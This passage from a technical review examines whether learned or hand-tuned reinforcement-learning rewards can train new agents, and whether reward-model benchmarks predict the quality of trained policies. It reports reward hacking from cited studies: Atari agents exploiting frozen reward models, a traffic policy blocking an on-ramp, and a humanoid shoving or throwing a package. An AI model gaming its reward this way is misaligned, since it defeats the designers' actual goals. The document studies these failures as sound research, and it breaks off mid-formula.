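with K as before. Take an agent that presses one of two buttons at every step, with γ = 0.9. The good button is worth 1 and the bad button 0. The reward model is exactly right about the good button but assigns 2 to the bad one, which the data contain once in a thousand presses. The average error is 0.002, which would look excellent in any report. The policy that maximises the reward model presses the bad button every time and earns 0 instead of 10.

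If the bad button appeared once in a million presses, the average error would fall to 0.000002 and the regret would still be 10. More data from the same source would make the error estimate more precise without making the policy safer.

A low enough error does guarantee low regret if K is finite. In the example with one bad press in a thousand, K is 1,000, so an average error below 0.00005, forty times smaller than the error that looked excellent, would keep the regret below 1. But K depends on what the optimal policy for the learned reward does, and in most environments the only practical way to find out is to train that policy.

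## Learned rewards that fail to train a second agent

Most experiments on learning from preferences train a policy on the learned reward. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, an agent trains on the reward model while people are still comparing clips of its behaviour, and papers usually report how well that agent performs. But the agent helped produce the reward by supplying the clips, so its success is weaker evidence that the reward is good than the success of a new agent trained on the finished reward.

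### How a reward can suit only one agent

The agent and the reward model learn in a loop. The agent acts, labellers compare clips of its behaviour, the experimenter refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the agent trains on the new version. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the agent starts doing it, labellers see clips of it, and the next version rates it lower. If the agent never tries that behaviour, labellers never see it and the error stays.

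Suppose an agent can go to a kitchen worth 10, or to a cellar or an attic, each worth 0. The table shows the reward the reward model assigns to each room as it receives more labels.

| Stage | Kitchen | Cellar | Attic | First agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any labels | 3 | 5 | 2 | Cellar |
| After labels on the cellar | 3 | 0 | 2 | Kitchen |
| After labels on the kitchen | 10 | 0 | 12 | Kitchen |

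In the last row the attic's score jumps to 12, because refitting a neural network can change its outputs in places where it has no data. By then the first agent has settled on the kitchen and hardly explores, so it keeps earning 10. A new agent starts by wandering at random, finds the attic and stays there, earning 0.

A relearning test checks whether a learned reward can train a second agent. The experimenter freezes the reward and uses it to train a new agent from scratch. The AIRL rewards in the maze failed this test, although the generators, the policies trained alongside them, behaved well.

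### Frozen rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the test on nine games. Their agents learned from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true game score. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the best run and trained an agent on it from scratch.

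Although the second agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside their reward models. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. In those games the reward model's scores rose during training while the true game score collapsed. The optimiser was successfully increasing the reward it was given, so the fault was in the reward model.

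Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. They concluded that if labelling continues, labellers can mark down an exploit as soon as the agent uses it often. This is a good argument for continuing to label while an agent trains, but it also means that the first agent's good behaviour depended on ongoing corrections, which a second agent trained on the frozen reward model would not receive.

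### A better first agent and worse successors

Ibarz and colleagues gave the frozen rewards about half a page and did not investigate why relearning fails. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program labelled pairs of 50-step clips by sampling preferences from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true reward, so the labels contained random errors but no systematic ones.

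Each run used 2,000 comparisons, spread over 50 rounds. McKinney and colleagues varied only how long the first agent trained between rounds. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or about 20,000 to 160,000 per round. For each training length, they learned ten rewards, then trained five fresh agents on each reward with the same algorithm and settings as the first agent.

A larger budget raised the first agent's true return but lowered the true return of new agents. A researcher who chose between these reward models by looking at the first agents would have picked the ones worse at training new agents.

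The learned reward differed between budgets, but the number of comparisons and the fresh agents' algorithm did not, so neither of those can explain this result. McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward model's training data. In an example from the 8-million-step budget, nearly all the clips showed high-reward behaviour, because the first agent had become good early and stayed so. In an example from the 1-million-step budget, the clips were spread much more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits when most of its data come from the high-reward region. Those data include many comparisons between good runs, but few that show how a robot gets from flailing to running, which a fresh agent needs to learn first.

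McKinney and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. They did not test it by changing the mix of clips while holding the budget fixed, for example by adding labelled clips of poor running to the high-budget data. The effect did not appear in a simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent starts in the lower left corner and earns 10 for reaching the lower right one. There the fresh agents did slightly better than the first ones, and more training did not noticeably hurt them, although the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps. They suggest that a grid this simple leaves little room for partial failure, because the first agent either finds the best policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

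If the hypothesis is right, the fault in HalfCheetah may differ from the one in Atari. The Atari agents found behaviour that scored highly on the reward model but not in the game, so the reward was wrong as a specification. A reward that guides agents poorly early in training could still be highest for good running, which would make it a correct specification but a poor training signal. True returns alone can't distinguish these faults, so it would help to compare the agents' scores on the learned reward as well. If the fresh agents score higher than the first agent on the learned reward but run worse, the learned reward is higher for the wrong behaviour. If they score lower on both the learned reward and the true return, they have failed to find behaviour that the learned reward scores more highly.

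### Five reward models instead of one

McKinney and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to isolating a cause. The "stay inside" world is a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers learned rewards from 2,500 comparisons and repeated the experiment with 20 seeds. For relearning, they calculated a near-optimal policy directly from the learned reward instead of training a second agent, which was possible because the grid is small. This removes most of the uncertainty about whether training had failed.

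When the reward model was a single network, some of the new policies did much better than the corresponding first agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. McKinney and colleagues then used an ensemble of five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its first agent, and the first agents performed about the same as before.

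The first agents spent most of their time inside, so the networks had little data on the outside room and their outputs there were close to arbitrary. A single network sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell, and the calculated policy went straight to it. Five networks rarely make the same mistake about the same cell. If one gives an outside cell a reward of 15 and the others give it 4, 2, 0 and −1, the average is 4, well below an inside cell's 10. When the errors are independent and equally large, averaging five networks cuts the typical error by more than half, but it doesn't reduce an error that all five share.

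This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a first agent's performance is a poor guide to the quality of its reward. Switching to ensembles eliminated the frequent failures in training a second agent, yet the first agents' performance barely changed. Ensembles might not work as well elsewhere. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks are simple and that larger systems may need different remedies.

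### Making rewards fit for reuse

Rewards inferred from demonstrations can fail in the same way. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) took rewards that a standard inverse reinforcement learning method had learned in simulated robot tasks, and retrained agents on them in the same tasks. In the Ant task, the retrained agent's return was negative. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the agents stopped improving well short of good performance.

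Sapora and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortcut in newer methods. Older methods trained a policy from scratch to completion on each candidate reward before adjusting the reward. Newer methods save a great deal of computation by alternating one small step on the reward with one small step on the policy, but they do this without testing whether the current reward could train an agent from scratch.

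They made three main changes to the newer approach:

- They kept the behaviour of all past policies in the data, so that the reward model would not forget what it had learned about earlier ones.
- They trained five reward models alongside five policies and averaged the rewards.
- They occasionally reset a policy to random weights during reward learning, which exposed the reward models to a beginner's behaviour again.

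Retrained agents then did much better, given enough training. The resets and the stored behaviour both widen the data, which McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis suggests would help. But the main comparison combines all the changes, and the method learns from demonstrations instead of preferences, so the result supports the hypothesis only indirectly.

Relearning doesn't always go badly, even without such measures. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) froze rewards learned from preferences and trained new agents on them. On a two-legged walking task, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the first ones, which Metcalf and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. On a four-legged version, new agents trained on an ordinary preference reward did worse than the first agents, matched them or beat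 them, depending on the number of labels.

Metcalf and colleagues' own reward model also learned to predict what happens after each action, using all of the agent's experience and not only the labelled clips. With more than 200 labels on the four-legged task, new agents trained on this reward outperformed the first agents and learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. A reward learned jointly with one agent can therefore train a new agent from scratch, but the only way to know whether it will is to train one.

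### Repaired rewards and longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applied the test to a different kind of learned reward. Its method starts with a faulty human-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In the paper's traffic simulator, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the trained policy raised it by blocking the highway's on-ramp. Each round of repair trains a policy on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a fixed reference policy. A program supplies preferences between the runs based on the true reward, and the method refits the correction to those preferences.

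New policies trained on the finished rewards with different random seeds again reached near-optimal behaviour in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators. This is encouraging because these tasks are much richer than a grid, but the results are averages over only three seeds.

How the repair works may be part of the reason. In these three tasks, every round restarts from the reference policy's weights instead of the last round's policy. The reward therefore has to train a policy afresh each time, much as in older inverse reinforcement learning methods, and any exploit found during training is added to the next set of comparisons.

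Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also kept training beyond the number of steps used during repair. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but it eventually declined in the insulin task. The insulin reward had passed the test with new seeds, yet it was reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation. Language models show a similar decline when trained for longer against a fixed reward model.

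Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during repair. That is sensible for someone who wants a working policy, but it means the experiment has validated the repaired reward only for that training budget. The repair corrected the exploits that policies found within that budget, and a policy trained for longer can find others.

### When only the first policy matters

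One can object that a learned reward's failure to train a second agent does not matter if only the first policy will be used. A company that wants a robot to walk can deploy the robot that walks and delete the reward model. McKinney and colleagues largely concede this for a policy that only has to work passably in the environment where it trained. They reply that the method has then learned a policy and not a reward, since the reward model only guided the training.

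I think both sides are right, because they are judging different things. The first agent's behaviour is good evidence about that agent, but it is misleading when a paper uses it to claim that the method has recovered what people want, or when someone else trains on the reward model.

Reusing a learned reward is attractive with language models because preference labels are expensive and new base models appear often. Training "from scratch" then means going back to a starting policy, not to random weights. A reward model that works for one model may not work for another, even one of similar size. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

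*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs becomes an inconsistent estimate once the policy has moved away. Even unlimited data from the starting policy would not make it converge on the right answer. The paper proposes refitting the reward model during training, with more weight on outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But it also fits each version of the reward model to the policy at that point in training, so the last version may train a different model poorly.

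Even if the base model stays the same, a stronger optimiser or a longer run raises this concern, because either can lead to behaviour that the first policy never produced. A relearning test is therefore most informative when it uses the model, algorithm, training budget and environment planned for the reuse. The environment matters because the reward model that Michaud and colleagues examined trained good agents in its original grid but would have failed in a changed one.

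## Designers who adjust a reward by watching the agent

Hand-written rewards can also come to suit one agent. Designers usually train an agent, watch it, change the reward and train again, keeping the version that worked with their own algorithm, settings and budget. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% reported designing their latest reward by trial and error. Each round is a small rollout evaluation, and a wrong conclusion in one round affects the reward used in the next.

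Booth and colleagues borrow the word "overfitting" from supervised learning for what can go wrong. Write M(r, D) for the average intended score of policies trained on reward r in a learning context D, meaning a particular algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to the context D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D) on average over a wider range of contexts D.

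### Hungry-Thirsty

Testing for this requires a task whose intended measure is known. Booth and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. An episode lasts 200 steps. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, but only if the agent isn't thirsty. At every step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The intended measure is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking doesn't count in itself.

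Each reward consists of four numbers, for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Written this way, the intended measure is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. They trained ten agents per reward and setting, and ranked the rewards by the agents' score on the intended measure, collected throughout training, so a reward that made learning fast could rank highly.

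They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. In a second experiment, they changed the algorithm for 107 rewards that human experts had written. DDQN is a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, while A2C, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly.

| Rewards | Contexts compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
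| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.07 means agreement on 53.5% of pairs, so a designer who knew which rewards worked best in one context could infer almost nothing about which would work best in the next.

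These figures look somewhat worse than they are, for two reasons. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal for a reward, as well as how training goes. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, but its tau is also low. Noise lowers the figures too, since two batches of ten agents would not rank 5,196 rewards identically even in the same setting.

Average scores can be very noisy. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] had an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward for its extreme gap, so luck had probably exaggerated the difference. They trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, and the resulting intervals were centred on about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference was still large and statistically significant.

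The best reward also changed with the context. At a discount factor of 0.99, it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the intended measure multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Neither the scaling nor the shift affects the optimal policy when every episode has the same length. At a discount factor of 0.5, the best reward was [−1, −1, 0, 1], which gives zero reward for being fed but thirsty. With both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 expert rewards was the intended measure itself.

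### Selecting for a match

Suppose the best possible policy in a task like this scores 100 by the intended measure. A designer is choosing between a reward given only for eating and a reward given for both eating and not being thirsty. The second reward gives so much for not being thirsty that its optimal policy seldom leaves the water. The table gives the score, by the intended measure, of the policy that each algorithm produces.

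| Reward | Hasty algorithm | Thorough algorithm | Perfect optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals only | 60 | 95 | 100 |
| Meals and water | 80 | 45 | 30 |

The hasty algorithm explores little, so with the first reward it seldom learns that it has to drink before it can eat. The second reward leads it to the water, and training ends before it finds the flaw in that reward, which is that it could skip most meals. The thorough algorithm learns to drink first with either reward, and with the second it has time to find the flaw.

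A designer with the hasty algorithm will keep the faulty reward, and one with the thorough algorithm will keep the correct one, even though both followed the same procedure and read their results correctly. With the hasty algorithm, the faulty reward leads to a shortfall of 20, of which 70 comes from the reward and −50 from the training. The correct reward leads to a shortfall of 40, all of it from the training. A designer who watches the agent's behaviour sees only the totals, and so chooses the reward that better suits the algorithm, whether or not that reward is correct.

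### Thirty experts and one grid

Booth and colleagues also watched people do this. They gave 30 participants from four US research universities an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the intended measure directly, yet 97% of participants added something to it.

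Booth and colleagues checked whether the submitted rewards specified the task by computing a near-optimal policy for each one with value iteration, a planning method that needs no trial and error. Poor training therefore can't explain a bad result. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to a policy as good as the one computed from the intended measure. This fell to 47% when food and water were as far apart as possible, meaning the other 53% failed to encode the task.

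The rewards may have survived testing because the simulator chose new corners for each training run. There were 12 possible placements, so a participant who trained four agents saw at most four of them.

The most common cause was that participants (83%) graded the states by how good they seemed, without working out what an agent would collect over time. One participant reasoned that being thirsty was worse than being hungry and submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 a step. Going to eat earns 1 for each meal, but the agent eventually gets thirsty and then loses 1 on every step that it is both hungry and thirsty on the way back to the water, which can be nine steps away even in the smaller of the two grids used.

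Booth and colleagues report that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfit their rewards, counting only those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy placements. They trained agents again on all of these participants' rewards, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, and counted a submission as overfit if another reward that the same person had tried clearly beat it under any of the three. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

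This second percentage is weaker evidence than the first. If the three algorithms rank rewards almost independently, a reward picked blindly from four will usually fail to come first under all three, and will often count as overfit. The 68% shows that the submitted rewards were fragile, but it doesn't show that tuning made them fragile. The study also covers only one toy task.

### The case for tuning the reward to the agent

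An older line of work treats the match between reward and agent as the thing to aim for. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what reward evolution would give an animal whose fitness depends on something else. They define the optimal reward for an agent A as

r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the history that A produces when it learns from r in an environment drawn at random, and F is the fitness of that history. The agent is part of the definition. Nothing in it requires r* to resemble F.

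Singh and colleagues introduced the Hungry-Thirsty task and searched 3,240 rewards for a Q-learning agent that lived for 75,000 steps. The agent's fitness was the number of steps it spent not hungry. The best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], where the first value applies when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, and the second when it is only hungry. Although fitness ignores thirst, every reward that beat the best fitness-based one punished a hungry agent more if it was also thirsty. The size of this extra punishment mattered a great deal, and 0.04 worked best. Some of the other rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

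*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that a reward different from the designer's own goal helps because the agent is limited, and that which reward works best depends on the limit. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Each time it eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm can be up to eight steps away. If the worm is beyond the bird's planning range, all actions look equally good and the bird moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current position, which made it search the corridors systematically.

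The bonus helped birds with intermediate planning ranges, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead did. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all. Once a bird could plan eight steps ahead, the designer's own reward was already optimal.

In a second version the bird couldn't see the worm until it reached it. These are the worms eaten per step:

| Agent | Worms per step |
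|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.0060 |
| Trained on the designer's own reward | 0.0000086 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Ideal agent that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The designer's own reward specifies the goal perfectly here, but the bird trained on it did far worse than one moving at random. The reward that worked best for training gave the recency bonus almost seven times the weight of eating.

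Singh and colleagues' findings don't contradict those of Booth and colleagues. Both groups found that the best reward depends on the learner, but they differ about what a reward is for. Singh and colleagues had a separate fitness function, so they could use the reward purely as a means of increasing fitness. Tuning a reward to the agent becomes risky when the designer has no other written statement of the goal, or when other people use the tuned reward to measure success.

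### When someone replaces the agent

A reward tuned to one agent's limits may not suit an agent with different limits. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward separately at each planning range, and they conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from using a reward other than the designer's own. A better planner could do worse when trained on the reward with a large novelty bonus than on the plain one, because it would also pursue novelty more effectively.

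Changing the environment may be less of a problem. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward for an agent with a faulty model of one grid, then used the same reward in a second grid that the agent also modelled badly. The agent earned 0.0782 per step with this reward, compared with 0.0806 with a reward tuned to the second grid and 0.0335 with the designer's own reward. The tuned reward corrected for a weakness that the agent had in both grids.

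Someone who upgrades the agent therefore has to tune the reward again, which requires knowing what the old reward was for. A thirst penalty of 0.04 could be part of the goal or there only to help Q-learning, and no one can tell which from the number alone. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once as a statement of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Designers can then adjust the second to suit each agent and score every agent by the first, which stays fixed. The advice also matters for comparing algorithms. If a team tunes a reward to its full system and then removes one component, performance may fall simply because the reward no longer fits. The same question of fit arises when a reward model that suits one language model is used to train another.

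### Language models that write rewards

Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of the trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a task description, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code. PPO trains a policy on each function that runs, and a fitness function supplied with the benchmark scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, with a summary of how its components changed during training, and writes 16 more. Each search has five rounds, and each task had five searches, so a single task could involve 400 training runs.

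Eureka's rewards beat the ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Ma, Liang and colleagues trained policies on all the final rewards with the same PPO settings, which other people had tuned to make the human rewards work. This favoured the human rewards, but Eureka had also chosen its rewards by their results under those settings. The comparison therefore shows which reward works better with this version of PPO. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm, citing Booth and colleagues. They give this as a reason for including training statistics in the feedback.

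Automation makes it easy to try many rewards, which makes designers more likely to pick one that happens to suit the training algorithm. Suppose 16 rewards specify a task equally well but differ in how well they suit PPO, and that these differences shift scores by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The reward that scores best under PPO will beat the average there by about 18 points on average, but its expected advantage is zero under another algorithm where the shifts are unrelated to those under PPO.

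Newer systems keep the basic loop. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree and feeds success rates and training statistics back to the language model. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards and prompts for a reward that "will help the agent learn the task", which is a request for a good training signal. *R2E* (2026) divides roles among parts of the system. It also addresses a weakness of earlier loops, which started each round from the latest version and so could lose a good reward after one bad round. Such losses matter because results vary so much. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate fails and that getting a good one takes several runs. One way to reduce the training needed is to refine the reward code without training a policy in every round, as a 2025 method called CARD does, according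 to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### A model as the judge

A fitness function can miss how the agent achieved its result. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that watches videos of the agent. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks and writes four or eight rewards in each of five rounds. SAC, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy on each reward. GPT-5 then scores videos of the policies on each subtask, describes what went wrong and revises the best reward.

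In one task, a humanoid robot has to push a package to a target. A policy from an early round moved the package there by leaning the robot's torso on it. The model detected the weak hand contact and changed the code to reward forward movement only while both hands touched the package. In the same task, Eureka, which receives only numbers, produced a policy that made the robot throw the package.

Lee and colleagues define the problem as finding the reward R that maximises S(L(E, R), I), where L is the learning algorithm, E the environment, I the instruction and S a score for how well the behaviour follows it. This is the optimal reward problem, with behaviour scored by how well it follows an instruction instead of by fitness. L and S stay fixed, so the solution is the reward that works best for that particular learning algorithm, as measured by S.

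To evaluate the results, Lee and colleagues used three random seeds per task. They recorded five videos of each trained policy and asked GPT-4.1 to rate each video four times on a scale from 1 to 5. They rescaled the average rating to run from 0 to 1 and called it alignment. They measured success with the simulator's own check.

| Tasks | Reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with a tabletop robot | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
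| 12 with a tabletop robot | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 with a tabletop robot | Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 with a humanoid | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 with a humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 with a humanoid | Human-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The human-written rewards came with the benchmarks, while both automated systems chose their rewards based on results under the same SAC setup. The human-written rewards' success rate of 0.08 is therefore poor evidence that they describe the tasks badly. The comparison with Eureka is fairer because both systems used the same language model, learner and computing budget.

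That comparison depends mostly on the judge. Each policy gets 20 ratings, but each task has only three seeds, and more ratings can't show how a fourth would have turned out. Asking the judge four times reduces its random variation but not a consistent bias towards, say, clumsy pushes. The loop keeps policies that its own judge, GPT-5, rates highly, so it will tend to keep those that GPT-5 overrates. Grading with a different model helps, unless the two models make the same mistakes.

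Comparisons with human judges give some idea of how large these errors can be. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a similar loop to train agents for a racing game, with GPT-4.1 comparing pairs of agents. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges 74% of the time when it had both video and driving data, and 63% when it had only video. The human judges agreed with one another 79% of the time. These figures may not carry over from comparing racing agents to rating robots, but Lee and colleagues' final ratings also relied on video.

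In the same study, the loop ran ten times with a person commenting on the best agent after each round, and all ten final agents stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track. When a language model wrote the comments instead, three out of ten did. The model's near-human agreement on pairs evidently wasn't enough for it to replace the person. The loop also chose rewards by how agents performed after 300 epochs of training, although the final agents trained for 1,500.

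Accuracy varies with the task and the model. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the better image more than 70% of the time in every task, while some smaller models did very well in one task and poorly in others. Strong optimisation can exploit such errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy directly on a model's predictions of whether a robot had finished its task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

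Reward Design Agent puts less optimization pressure on its judge, because the judge only picks among at most 40 rewards in a search and never supplies the reward itself. After a search with 40 training runs, it would take little extra work to train another policy on the winning reward with a second algorithm and have people watch the result.

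## Predicting the result of training from benchmark scores

Even one extra training run of a language model is expensive, and can cost more than building the reward model did. Developers therefore often choose the reward model with the best benchmark score and train a policy only on that one, which makes sense if the score predicts how well the trained policy will perform. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether it does by training policies on a set of reward models and comparing the results with the scores.

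### What a full run costs

*RewardBench 2* gives unusually complete figures. Its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI, trained policies with 8 billion parameters on H100 GPUs.

| Step | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark | about 0.13 |
| Training that reward model for one pass over its data | 64 |
| Training a policy on it with PPO (two days on 16 GPUs) | 768 |

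The first figure is correct only if the eight minutes of scoring used one GPU, which fits the reported total of about 30 GPU hours for 160 reward models. On that assumption, one PPO run takes as much compute as 5,760 benchmark scores.

The 768 GPU hours cover one policy, trained with one group of settings and one random seed. A fair test needs several settings, since a bad result may come from the training, and several seeds to show how much of the result is luck. Three settings with three seeds each would take 6,912 GPU hours per reward model. The developers tested 113 reward models with best-of-N and ran PPO on 17 of them. A single PPO run for each of the 113 would have taken about 87,000 GPU hours, more than the 55,000 their whole project used.

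Someone also has to judge the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They needed 12,190 votes over six days to rank nine trained policies and three reference models. They stopped at nine reward models because full training runs were "prohibitively expensive", but their main text doesn't give the cost in GPU hours.

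The RLHF recipe for NVIDIA's models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does not either, but it does give the length of the run, which was around 800 steps with a batch size of 128 and eight responses per prompt. If the batch size is the number of prompts, the policy wrote about 820,000 responses of up to 12,000 tokens each, and a reward model with 72 billion parameters scored them all.

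### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first benchmark built for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The score is the share of items where the reward model ranks the better response higher, averaged over the chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning categories.

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations to be a benchmark with a tested link between its scores and the results of training. It has two parts. The first contains 16,038 human votes comparing responses from 20 well-known chatbots. The second uses questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and tests whether the reward model can pick out the correct responses among 32 from the same model. Across the two parts, they computed 12 metrics in 12 domains.

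To find out which metrics matter, the researchers trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and changed only the reward model. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the "chosen" one, paired with one of the others as the "rejected" one. The researchers then trained each copy on its reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without generating new responses during training.

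The table shows each reward model's average accuracy on the checkable questions and the Arena Score of the policy it trained.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable questions | Arena Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
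| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did much better than the 20-billion-parameter version. The differences are modest. The best policy leads the worst by 44 Elo points, which means that people would prefer it about 56% of the time.

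Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena Scores best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots as a whole predicted almost nothing. This makes sense, because a reward model can learn that one chatbot is usually better than another without being able to tell apart 16 answers from the same model, and only the second skill matters in training. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted more than its average accuracy, with correlations of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

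These correlations rest on only nine policies, so a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The 0.77 was also selected from at least 74 combinations of metric and domain that the paper plots against the same nine results, and the best of 74 will look good partly by luck. Such correlations can also depend heavily on one reward model. Without Athene-RM-70B, the correlation between the table's two columns drops from 0.60 to 0.33.

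The old *RewardBench* did worse, and its scores correlated negatively with the Arena Scores. But Frick and colleagues chose their reward models from its high scorers. Similarly, height may not predict skill well among professional basketball players, who have already been selected for height, although it does in the general population. The negative correlation is a good reason not to choose between two top scorers by their rank on that leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a low scorer would have trained an equally good policy.

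### Ten reward models with known errors

When human voters are the standard, nobody can compute how far a policy fell short. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a simulated ground truth. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, each with a different share of the labels flipped at random, then used each one to train a policy. Any of the ten can serve as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, so ten training runs yield 90 pairs of gold and proxy. The reward models and the policies all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

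For each pair they computed

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

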